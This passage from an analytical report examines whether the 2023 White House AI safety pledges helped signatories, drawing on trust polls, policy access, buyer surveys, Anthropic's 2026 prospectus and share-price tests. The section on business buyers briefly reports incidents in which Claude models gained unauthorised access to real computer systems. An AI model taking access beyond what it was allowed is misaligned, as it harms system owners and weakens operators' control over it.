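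Trust might also have fallen further without the pledge. Americans were growing more wary of technology companies in general. In a 2019 Fox News poll, 35% of voters considered big technology companies a greater threat to the country's future than big government, and by 2026, 52% did (Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026)). That broader decline could have hidden a small gain for AI companies from the pledge.

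The effect could also be too small for a national poll to pick up. If one adult in ten heard about the pledge, and trust among those people rose by ten percentage points, the national figure would rise by one point. Gallup's 2023 survey had a margin of error of up to 1.8 points. The poll questions were also imprecise. Gallup asked about "businesses", which includes any bank or shop with a chatbot, and Pew's respondents may have been thinking about their jobs.

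Polls about named companies are better suited to the question, although the most complete ones cover a later period. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) used daily surveys by the research company Morning Consult to track net trust, the share of American adults who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it. Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust fell by 1.5 to 5.5 points for all four brands in the comparison whose owners had never signed the White House commitments (DeepSeek, Character.AI, Perplexity and xAI). Of the six brands that belonged to signatories, three gained and three lost. Google's Gemini rose 6 points, and Anthropic and Apple Intelligence rose a little over 1 each, while Microsoft Copilot fell 0.6, OpenAI 2.2 and Meta AI 5.

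That pattern favours the signatories, but the pledge probably did not cause it. The changes began almost two years after most of them had signed, and Gemini and Meta AI, whose owners signed on the same day, are about as far apart as Gemini and xAI. People judge these brands by other things, including what they already think of Google or Facebook.

Anthropic is the obvious company to examine for signs that a cautious reputation earned public trust. In March and April 2026, even after a rush of new users to Claude earlier that year, 73% of American adults had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic, while 17% trusted it and 9% did not. By comparison, 32% trusted OpenAI and 23% did not, so the two companies had almost the same net trust. Among people who had an opinion, about 65% trusted Anthropic, 58% trusted OpenAI and 72% trusted Gemini. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in this group is consistent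 with caution earning some trust, but people who know a less famous company may differ from the general public in many ways, and Gemini had a higher share than either company.

In May 2026 Morning Consult also asked 1,048 adults which statements about American AI companies they agreed with. After three years of public commitments, only 13% agreed that the companies were sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products might do, while 33% agreed that they dismiss or play down legitimate concerns. The format may have kept all the figures low, since only 31% agreed with even the most popular favourable statement, that the companies make information easier to find.

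Voters also continued to prefer mandatory rules to voluntary commitments. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters, 65% chose required government review of the most capable models and 22% chose voluntary review. Despite public distrust, more people used the products. According to Laughlin, the share of Americans who said they used AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026, and it kept rising after trust began to fall in late 2025.

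### Whether warnings worked as advertising

Some critics thought that talk of danger helped the companies in another way, by making their products sound powerful. Their best example is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published in May 2023 and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed. It called for making the risk of human extinction from AI a global priority on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.

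Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, had made the case in the Los Angeles Times two months earlier. He argued that a business can hardly ignore a technology that might end civilisation, and that the company issuing the warning appears to understand the technology better than anyone. The warning also draws attention to future systems and away from the faults of present ones, such as invented facts. On this view, fear of missing out would bring in customers even if they did not trust the companies. That would fit the rise in chatbot use among a distrustful public.

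Defenders of the statement can point out that some signers had no AI product to sell, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks. A warning of extinction is also a strange way to protect a business from regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's July poll, 70% of voters agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, and most voters polled wanted AI development to slow down. After Bhopal, chemical companies had instead tried to reassure their neighbours. Merchant and the statement's defenders could both be right, since a sincere warning can still bring in customers.

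The polls of 2023 cannot show whether the warnings attracted buyers, because people can agree with a warning without buying a product because of it. A proper test would show the warning to a random half of a group of business buyers and compare what each half was willing to pay. Sales figures are a poor substitute, because ChatGPT was a household name months before the extinction statement and anyone curious about its abilities could try it for free. Even if the warnings did attract buyers, they advertised AI in general, so a buyer impressed by the statement could go to Meta, whose chief executive did not sign it, as easily as to OpenAI.

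## 2023 to 2026: the signatories' place in policymaking

From 2023, officials often consulted AI companies that the public distrusted. Executives of companies that signed the White House commitments advised senators in private, joined a federal advisory board and gave government scientists early access to new models. A role in policymaking is valuable if it lets a company shape a rule, or prepare for one sooner than its rivals. Comparing the list of companies invited with the list of signatories gives a rough test of whether companies gained this role by signing.

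### Meetings, boards and testing agreements

The leading developers had the government's attention before they signed the pledges. At a White House meeting on 4 May 2023, Biden urged their chief executives to take responsibility for the safety of their products, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Twelve days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) found that participants in that subcommittee's AI hearings in 2023 and 2024 came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. In June 2023, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early access to their models for safety research.

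The July ceremony gave signatories a public appearance with the president, but no further say over the text.

On 13 September the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened a series of nine AI Insight Forums. Schumer had said that "most of the leaders in the AI industry and some of the skeptics" would come, VentureBeat reported. The Hill reported that 22 panellists attended, along with more than 60 senators by Schumer's count. They met for three hours behind closed doors, and the senators asked how Congress should write a law on AI. Every panellist agreed that the government should regulate AI, but they did not settle how, or which agency should do it.

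Britain invited many more guests to its summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In a smaller session on the second day, governments and leading developers agreed to work together on testing new models before release. The companies at that session included Mistral AI of France and Elon Musk's xAI, neither of which had signed the White House commitments.

In April 2024 the US Department of Homeland Security named 22 people to an AI Safety and Security Board. According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS establishes AI Safety and Security Board*, they were to meet every quarter and advise the department on the safe use of AI in essential services such as energy, transport and banking. That November the board published a framework of voluntary responsibilities for AI developers, cloud companies and infrastructure operators, so a company on the board could help write advice for its own customers.

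In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new office in the Commerce Department, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI giving it access to their major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, the institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Through such tests, companies get advice from government specialists in weapons and hacking, and can show officials which tests are practical.

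| Place | Signatories that had one | Signatories that did not | Technology companies that had one without signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Senate forum, September 2023 | Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir | Adobe, Amazon, Cohere, Inflection, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | Hugging Face, Musk's companies |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | All except Adobe | Adobe | Alibaba, Hugging Face, Mistral AI, Tencent, xAI and others |
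| Homeland security board, April 2024 | Adobe, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI | Cohere, Inflection, Meta, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | AMD, Cisco |
| US testing agreements, August 2024 | Anthropic, OpenAI | The other fourteen | None |

### Whether signing earned the place

Some companies took part without signing the pledges. Musk and Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, which hosts downloadable AI models, sat on the panel at the first Senate forum. The chip designer AMD and the network equipment maker Cisco had seats on the homeland security board. Signing also did not guarantee a place. Stability AI, Cohere and Salesforce signed in September 2023 but were not included in the first forum or on the board. Meta, one of the first signatories, was also left off the board. The homeland security secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, said the department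 had deliberately excluded social media companies.

The dates also weaken the case that the pledge earned companies their invitations. IBM, Nvidia and Palantir signed on 12 September, and their chief executives attended Schumer's Senate forum the next morning. His office can hardly have invited them because of a day-old signature, though it may have known that they were about to sign. Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023) reports that Schumer pointed after the forum to the commitments some participants had made, but this does not show that the pledge decided who was invited.

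Size explains the guest lists better, though not completely. Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the largest technology companies in the world, and a senator planning a law on AI would have wanted to hear from them whatever they had signed. But Amazon was missing from the first forum, while Anthropic, which had only a few hundred employees, sent its co-founder Jack Clark. Anthropic and OpenAI, like Google, had models near the frontier. That would also explain why the US government signed its first two testing agreements with two fairly young companies, since it had most to learn from the strongest models.

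Inflection and Anthropic were both young companies that had recently raised large sums, and both signed the White House commitments in July, but only Anthropic had a place at the first forum. Signing therefore doesn't explain the difference. Anthropic may have owed its place to a better model, a reputation for caution or contacts from the May meeting. The comparison stops being useful in March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff.

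People with a stake in the pledge did credit it. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* quotes Shannon Kellogg, a public policy executive at Amazon, as saying that it had "served as a foundation" for work with policymakers and with governments abroad. In September 2023, InvestorPlace's *Nvidia's White House AI Safety Pledge Means Nothing for NVDA Stock Investors* predicted that closer ties with the government were more likely to raise Nvidia's share price in the long run than to hold it down. Neither Kellogg nor the InvestorPlace article cited a meeting, a rule or a contract that a signatory would have missed without the pledge.

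The testing agreements are the benefit that companies most plausibly gained by keeping a promise. The signatories had promised to let outside experts test their models, and an agreement with the Safety Institute was a demanding way to do it. But the benefit came from handing over a model, not from making the promise, since most signatories had made the same promise and had no such agreement.

### From the pledge to the executive order

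The companies may have gained more from the wording of the commitments than from the invitations. In July 2023 the White House announced in the fact sheet preserved by AGORA that it was developing an executive order on AI, and Davis Wright Tremaine advised clients that the commitments might shape future rules. Biden signed the order on 30 October. Its title repeated the words "safe, secure, and trustworthy" from the pledge, and the White House said the order built on the work that had led 15 companies to make their commitments.

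Several of the promises reappeared in the order, usually in a changed form:

| What signatories promised | What the order did |
|---|---|
| To test models for dangerous abilities | Required developers of very large models to give the government their red-teaming results, and told a federal agency to write testing guidelines |
| To protect unreleased model weights | Required the same developers to report how they protected the weights |
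| To mark AI-made sound and pictures | Told the Commerce Department to study and recommend methods, without requiring private companies to use them |
| To publish a report on each significant new model | Required private reports to the government, with no duty to publish |

A company gains when a rule requires what it already does. Suppose a new law makes every developer run tests that cost $5 million a year. A signatory that already spends $4 million on such tests pays $1 million more, while a newcomer pays the full $5 million. The signatory has also had time to train staff and find out which tests work.

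The October order gave signatories little of that advantage. Its reporting duties applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, roughly five times what outsiders estimated GPT-4 had used. A newcomer without enormous sums to spend on chips fell far below the threshold and had nothing to report. The companies closest to the threshold were mostly signatories. Like the July text, the order applied to future systems.

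The order may have helped the companies more by taking the place of stricter rules. In his May testimony, Altman had proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke those licences. The order required reports but no licence, so a developer could release a model without the government's permission. How much the companies gained from this depends on whether Congress would otherwise have passed a tougher law, which disputes between the parties made doubtful.

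The wording shared by the pledge and the order does not show that the companies wrote the order. White House officials had helped draft the commitments and may have reused their own ideas in the order. The order also gave federal agencies many tasks on subjects that the pledge barely touched, such as immigration and the government's own use of AI.

### Influence and the charge of capture

Critics said the companies might be using those meetings for regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence produces policy that serves its private interests over those of the public. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, examined how this might happen in American AI policy. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups. They did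 not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time. Two of the researchers then independently sorted the answers.

Agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials think about, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academic research in 10, and control over the information that reaches officials in 9. Status, the tendency of officials to defer to people they admire, came up in 7. A private session with 60 senators offers a chance to use several of these forms of influence at once.

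Most of the interviewees nevertheless did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The majority feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, including industry self-regulation. The White House commitments, which had no inspectors or penalties, fit that fear better than they fit the familiar complaint that large companies want strict rules to keep out small ones. The interviews are evidence of what informed outsiders believed, but they cannot show how much any meeting changed a policy. The table of mechanisms may also have prompted some of the answers.

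Altman's licensing proposal revived an old complaint in economics about strict rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes how established companies can gain from costly regulation if it costs their rivals more. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) puts part of the blame on ignorance, because officials who know they don't understand a technology turn to the dominant companies for expertise, and those companies have interests of their own.

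In October 2025, David Sacks, President Donald Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics" and complained of inaccurate claims about the company's positions. He argued that Anthropic had no reason to harm start-ups, which were among its most important customers, and that SB 53, the California safety law it had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Altman had likewise said in 2023 that strict rules should apply only above a certain level of capability.

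Exempting small companies answers much of the charge, since a rule can't keep a start-up out of the market if the start-up doesn't have to follow it. It is a weaker answer for a company growing towards the threshold, which will face its first compliance costs just as it becomes a serious competitor. Exemptions also don't address the fear of Wei and colleagues' interviewees that companies would use their influence to keep the rules weak.

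The signatories had made the same eight commitments, but they did not lobby as a bloc on binding laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill of 2024. Anthropic asked for changes and, after legislators made many of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

### After January 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was signed. The reporting duties lapsed, and companies that had benefited from a federal rule close to their own practice immediately lost that benefit. The Department of Homeland Security also ended the memberships of its advisory committees. The Safety Institute survived as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Anthropic and OpenAI continued to work with it. The companies could still offer access to new models to officials who wanted to know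 what those models could do.

A Trump administration order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to voluntarily submit new models for safety tests for 30 days before general release. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that an earlier version had asked for 90 days and that lobbying shortened the period. If so, the lobbying allowed developers to start selling each new model up to two months earlier. Any developer could benefit, whether or not it had signed a pledge in 2023.

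Later that summer the White House sent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google a draft framework for the tests. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger thezvi called the framework voluntary in name but mandatory in practice. Altman, who was in Washington to preview a new model, told reporters that he was open to mandatory testing before release but that the "right version matters a lot". OpenAI, Anthropic and Google stood out because they built the strongest American models. The 2023 signatories might have hoped for early access to drafts like this one, and all three recipients had signed, but so had Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

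Access did not protect the signatories from sudden government decisions. On 12 June the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because of concern about their hacking abilities, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone a day later. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. OpenAI also limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models that month, reportedly at the government's request, which suggests that the restrictions on Anthropic were not punishment for its views on safety, even though the company was also fighting the Pentagon in court. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that investors should have expected officials to intervene once companies built something powerful enough to frighten people.

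In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that its positions on safety and regulation might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the forms this could take, including investigations, selective enforcement, and worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. Anthropic said that it nevertheless expected to keep supporting political groups and speaking out on policy.

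Anthropic also stated in the filing that regulators had already used its disclosures to justify closer scrutiny of it than of less transparent competitors, and that the rules it campaigned for could slow its own growth. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes these passages at length. The sixth White House commitment asked companies to make this sort of disclosure. If regulators do respond that way, a company that keeps the promise well may draw more scrutiny than one that publishes little.

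These warnings are weak evidence of actual losses. The quoted passages give no monetary estimate of the damage, and a company preparing to sell shares has a legal reason to mention everything that might go wrong. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) counted 69,800 words in Anthropic's list of risks, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. The News International's *Anthropic warns government pressure could hurt customer ties ahead of IPO* (2026) noted that companies often warn investors about changes in regulation, particularly if they sell to the government.

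Anthropic kept its access to the president despite his hostility. In September 2026 Trump mocked Amodei online as a "perfect little angel". The same month, according to Lansing, Amodei attended Trump's meeting of AI executives and had a private dinner with him beforehand, where they reportedly discussed regulation. In October Anthropic's representatives were promoting their own safety bill in Congress. Anthropic's later campaigning and its refusals to the Pentagon are more likely causes of Trump's hostility than the safety pledge, which its rivals had also signed.

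## 2023 to 2026: business customers and investors

Anthropic cited the White House commitments to customers and investors two months after signing them. On 25 September 2023, it announced that Amazon, which had also signed, would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic for a minority stake. Anthropic's *Expanding access to safer AI with Amazon* (2023) mentions that the two companies had "independently supported a set of voluntary safety commitments led by the White House". It also cites the Responsible Scaling Policy, then six days old, and promises to test new models before deployment, as the policy requires.

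Most of the announcement is about benefits other than safety. Amazon's cloud customers were asking for Claude. The legal publisher LexisNexis was using it for search and drafting, the investment firm Bridgewater was building an assistant for its analysts, and the travel publisher Lonely Planet had cut the cost of producing itineraries by almost 80%. Amazon would become Anthropic's main cloud provider, and Anthropic would train its models on Amazon's chips.

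Mentioning a pledge is easy, so a seller will do it even if few buyers care. The pledge influenced a buyer only if that buyer would otherwise have chosen another supplier, paid less or waited. It probably did not influence Amazon, which had signed the same text and so could learn little about Anthropic from Anthropic's signature. Amazon also had a more obvious reason to invest in Anthropic, since its main rivals in cloud computing already had strong models to offer, Microsoft through OpenAI and Google through its own laboratories.

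Amazon could have learned more about Anthropic from the Responsible Scaling Policy, because few companies had anything like it. But Anthropic published the policy only six days before the companies announced their $4 billion deal, and deals that large are rarely negotiated so quickly. The policy therefore probably affected the deal only if Amazon knew about it before publication.

### What a large company checks before it buys

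Several departments of a large company usually help choose an AI supplier. Engineers try the models on the company's own tasks. Security staff ask how the supplier keeps intruders out and what it does with customers' data, and lawyers negotiate over who pays if something goes wrong. "Safety" can come up at every stage, but it mostly means safety for the customer.

| What the buyer checks | What can satisfy the buyer | What the White House commitments offered |
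|---|---|---|
| Security of the service | Audits and the buyer's own tests | Protection of unreleased model weights; rewards for reporting flaws |
| Data handling | Contract terms on storage and on training with customers' data | Research on privacy |
| Reliability | Trials on the buyer's own work | Public reports on new models' abilities and limits |
| Legal indemnity | A contract in which the supplier agrees to pay certain legal costs | Nothing |

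The White House commitments gave customers no rights, but suppliers also made contractual promises that business customers could enforce in court. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over the output of its Copilot assistants and to pay any damages. OpenAI made a similar offer in November.

The tests that made the White House commitments distinctive concerned biological weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. A bank may approve of a supplier testing its models for biological weapons risks, but it has little business reason to pay extra for this, because a disaster would hurt the bank just as much if another supplier's model caused it.

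The two kinds of safety became more closely related once customers let AI agents act inside their computer systems. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* described misbehaving models as an "operational risk" that grows as agents gain autonomy and access, and listed legal liability and loss of customers' trust among the possible consequences. Anthropic has reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Customers who use agents have an obvious reason to want a supplier that tests for that behaviour, but few were using AI this way in 2023.

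The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published an early account of how companies chose AI models, *16 Changes to the Way Enterprises Are Building and Buying Generative AI* (Wang and Xu, 2024). It drew on conversations with dozens of leaders at large companies and a survey of 70 more. The leaders' top reasons for adopting a model were its reasoning ability, reliability and ease of access. Several had adopted Anthropic's models largely because they could take in 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) at once.

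The leaders feared that AI suppliers would mishandle confidential data and that AI would invent answers, which could bring bad publicity. They might have called both of these safety concerns. Air Canada had recently had to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. Many companies therefore used AI only for internal work or had an employee check the output before a customer saw it.

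Buyers concerned about data also turned to cloud providers they already used. Of the companies surveyed, 72% accessed their model through an API, and more than half of those used a version hosted by their cloud provider. Users of Microsoft's cloud generally preferred OpenAI, and users of Amazon's preferred Anthropic or Cohere. Through the Amazon deal, Anthropic therefore probably gained customers who trusted Amazon with their data, wanted to avoid a long purchasing process, and had no need to judge Anthropic's pledges.

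### Customers and the OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. *What OpenAI customers should do amid potential staff mutiny* (Wahba, 2023) reported that some 700 of about 770 employees threatened to quit unless he returned. For several days, customers had to consider whether OpenAI would survive.

The news site The Information reported that more than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic over that weekend, while others approached Google Cloud and Cohere. Many considered moving to OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. Amazon set up a team to answer questions from OpenAI's customers. The figure of 100 came from a single unnamed person, and contacting Anthropic did not mean switching to it. Altman returned within days, and OpenAI later said it had not lost a customer during the crisis.

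The customers who spoke publicly talked about continuity. "We chose OpenAI because of its perceived stability," said the founder of DSQ Solutions, as quoted in Fortune (2023). The chief information officer of the lender Rocket Mortgage, quoted in *ChatGPT Competitors See Opportunity in Management Churn*, said that the upheaval at OpenAI had not changed the lender's AI strategy, but that the lender could easily switch suppliers if it lost confidence in OpenAI. Even if an AI supplier tests its models carefully, it puts its customers at risk if it might lose most of its staff in a week.

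Every rival that the worried customers considered had signed the White House commitments, as had OpenAI, so the pledge cannot explain which ones they turned to. Anthropic's reputation for caution may have helped it, since a careful company might seem less likely to collapse. Anthropic also had one of the few models that could replace GPT-4 for many tasks, and the customers who called Google and Cohere were evidently looking for any capable substitute.

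The crisis also gave buyers a reason to worry about unusual safeguards. OpenAI's board had power over the company so that it could put the non-profit's mission ahead of profit, and its use of that power nearly broke up the company. Anthropic has a similar arrangement. According to its share prospectus, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. A customer might see the trust as proof that Anthropic is serious about safety, or as another way a supplier could change course without warning.

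### Surveys of buyers

The survey result most favourable to safety comes from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invested in Anthropic. Its report *2024: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2024) surveyed 600 IT decision-makers at American companies with at least 50 employees. When companies moved to a new language model, the reason they gave most often was "security and safety considerations" (46%), followed by price (44%), performance (42%) and wider capabilities (41%).

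Those figures are too close to rank, since even a random sample of 600 has a margin of error of about four percentage points. Menlo also combined security and safety in a single answer, so a manager worried about leaked customer records would have chosen the same option as one worried about bioweapons. Other answers in the survey suggest that everyday risks such as data leaks mattered more. Asked why AI trials had failed, 21% of respondents blamed data privacy and 15% blamed invented answers and similar technical faults.

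Menlo itself attributed Anthropic's growth to its product, reporting that some companies switched from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet when the new model, released in June 2024, became the best available. This fits the 46% figure if security is a minimum requirement for every supplier. Suppose a bank rejects any supplier that fails its security review, both OpenAI and Anthropic pass, and the bank picks Claude because it writes better code. The bank's manager may truthfully name both security and performance as reasons, but only performance explains why the bank chose Anthropic over OpenAI.

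Performance mattered more to buyers in Menlo's next survey. Menlo Ventures (2025) questioned 150 technical leaders at start-ups and companies with 5,000 or more employees, from 30 June to 10 July 2025. Buyers consistently chose the most capable models over cheaper and faster ones. In the previous year, 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier, 23% had changed nothing and 11% had switched supplier. Claude held 42% of the market for writing code, twice OpenAI's share.

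Anthropic could gain market share even though few customers switched suppliers. Menlo found in 2024 that companies typically used three or more models, so a customer could move work to Claude without dropping its other models. Customers could also start new projects on Claude.

Menlo disclosed in both surveys that it had invested in Anthropic. According to Gülen (2025), the firm led one of Anthropic's funding rounds and joined the next, which valued the company at $61.5 billion. A report that Anthropic is winning could raise the value of Menlo's stake. a16z has the opposite conflict. Its survey of 100 executives at very large companies found OpenAI well ahead, and The Decoder notes that a16z is an investor in OpenAI.

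| Survey and date | Sample | What it measured | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo, 2023 | – | Share of the business market | 50% | 12% | – |
| Menlo, autumn 2024 | 600 US technology decision-makers | Share of the business market | 34% | 24% | – |
| Menlo, summer 2025 | 150 technical leaders | Share of AI work in regular use | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| Menlo, late 2025 | 500 US executives | Share of business use or spending | 27% | 40% | 21% |
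| a16z, about the start of 2026 | 100 executives at very large companies | Companies using the supplier's models in regular work | 78% | 44% | – |
| a16z, same survey | The same 100 executives | Share of spending on models | 56% | – | – |

The late-2025 figures are Menlo's, as reported by Aigazine, which describes them as shares of usage, though other accounts describe them as shares of spending. Menlo and a16z also surveyed different groups. In 2025, Menlo surveyed people building AI applications, including start-ups, which were the natural customers for a model that excelled at coding. Its survey left out revenue from ChatGPT and from Anthropic's own applications. The a16z survey covered companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue, many of which had bought OpenAI's products early.

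A company can also use both suppliers, so the a16z usage figures add up to more than 100%. a16z compared them with a panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies compiled by the data firm Yipit, in which about 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic. The a16z survey also found that Anthropic had made the largest gains of any leading developer since May 2025, even when AI coding start-ups were excluded. Investors on both sides therefore agree that Anthropic grew quickly, but disagree about which company was ahead.

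The timing of that growth gives little reason to think that signing the pledges brought in customers. At the end of 2023, five months after OpenAI and Anthropic signed the White House commitments and three months after Anthropic published its own policy, OpenAI still had half of the business market by Menlo's count. Menlo says Anthropic's rise began with the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and sped up after new models in February and May 2025. A reputation for safety could still have helped keep Anthropic on buyers' shortlists until it had a better model to sell, but surveys of market share would not measure that effect.

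### What Anthropic's prospectus adds

Anthropic's S-1 of October 2026 shows a safety-minded supplier's sales more fully than any survey. Revenue for the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, up from $1.16 billion in the same period of 2025. Kahn (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that roughly 80% of this revenue came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice.

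Anthropic's S-1 filing gives potential investors several reasons why businesses choose Claude. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, picks out two: Anthropic builds the model to follow written rules about safety and honesty, and the newest version does the same work for about 40% less than the one before. However, Anthropic uses conditional wording when it refers to enterprises attracted by its "safety-focused positioning", so that sentence does not establish whether safety has attracted any particular customer.

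The conditional phrase is only weak evidence that safety brought in few sales, because investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus and lawyers therefore prefer cautious wording. Dario Amodei was more direct when he told Fortune that Anthropic had found "synergies" between its safety research and models that appeal to companies. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he said. Amodei has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible, since research that prevents fabricated answers and failures to follow instructions makes a better product, whether or not the company has made a pledge.

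Model versions less than six months old earned Anthropic more than $13.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, over 80% of its $17 billion revenue. According to Menlo, 45% of Anthropic's customers were using Claude Sonnet 4 within a month of Claude 4's release in 2025. Customers wanted the latest models, but that doesn't mean they would have left Anthropic without them, because someone who had picked Anthropic for its caution would also have upgraded.

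The months when Claude had stronger competition offer a better comparison between quality and reputation. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 47% in the third, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). The larger base explains only part of the change, because the amount added also fell, from about $6.9 billion to $5.4 billion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) connected the slowdown with Anthropic's models being weaker than competitors' models, saying that people disliked several versions of Claude Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra.

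A few disappointing models should have mattered less if customers had bought Claude mainly for a reputation for safety. But Mowshowitz mentions other possible causes, including seasonal demand and problems with how long Anthropic's Fable model retains data, which a customer's security staff would check. Anthropic also lowered prices on new versions and gave discounts in contracts, which reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Nolan thought this might reflect competition from cheaper models. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon may also have won or lost it customers.

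Cost was a growing concern even before that. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes an early investor in Anthropic as saying that companies were starting to notice how much they spent on Claude. The chief executive of Mill, a customer-facing technology company, called the risk that businesses would switch to cheaper models "existential". If buyers highly valued Anthropic's reputation for caution, they should pay more for Claude than for an equally capable model from a less careful company. Anthropic did charge premium prices, but its models were often among the best, so buyers could have been paying extra for quality alone.

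The prospectus also attributes 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers who used the models in violation of Anthropic's policies or terms, as Fried (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*. These customers, who brought in roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, were certainly not paying for the safety rules. Some outside experts thought that much of the revenue came from distillation, in which a developer queries a rival's model on a huge scale to train its own. Strict enforcement would have cost Anthropic some of that money, at least in the short run.

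Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue over those nine months, or some $8 billion, while nearly 2,000 customers paid $1 million or more a year. If even one of the five chose Anthropic for its caution, its reputation could have brought in a great deal of revenue, and a survey of several hundred ordinary companies could easily miss this. The figures Fried reports don't include the largest customers' reasons for choosing Anthropic.

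Nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, a route Wang and Xu had described in 2024. Its sales therefore depended heavily on other signatories. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributed the company's lead over its competitors largely to its early focus on business customers. That focus may have been related to safety, since businesses are more willing than the general public to pay for reliability. But a company can focus on businesses without making a safety pledge, and that focus would have paid off either way once companies began to spend heavily on AI.

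### What a share-price test could detect

Share prices can be used to measure what investors thought of a pledge. Four of the July signatories had publicly traded shares: Amazon, Google (through its parent, Alphabet), Meta and Microsoft. If investors expected signing to make the companies money, the shares should have had a positive abnormal return when the news came out on Friday 21 July 2023.

The trouble is that shares also move for many unrelated reasons. Suppose each company's daily abnormal return typically varies by 1.5% (its standard deviation), and that the four vary independently. The average of the four then varies by

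1.5% ÷ √4 = 0.75%.

By chance alone, the average would be more than about twice that far from zero on only one day in 20, so a movement caused by the pledge would have to exceed roughly 1.5% to stand out. For a company worth $1 trillion, that is $15 billion. The test would probably have missed a gain of $5 billion for each such company, even though that would be a large gain from a promise to do mostly what the company already did.

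Even this calculation is generous. Large technology companies tend to rise and fall together, so four of them supply less information than four unrelated companies. With a correlation of 0.3 between any two, the average varies by

1.5% × √((1 + 3 × 0.3) ÷ 4) ≈ 1.03%,

and the threshold rises to about 2%, or $20 billion for the same company. Counting three days instead of one, to catch investors who reacted early or late, raises the threshold to about 2.5% even if the companies are independent. The climate study by Fisher-Vanden and Thorburn could detect losses of around 1% because it had 117 announcements. With the same daily variation, that many independent announcements would bring the three-day threshold down to about 0.5%.

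Other events also make the signing days hard to use. On the July signing day, funds that track the Nasdaq-100 were preparing for a special rebalancing the following Monday, which reduced the weight of the largest companies, including all four signatories. Microsoft and Alphabet published quarterly results that Tuesday, so a longer window would include much bigger news than the pledge.

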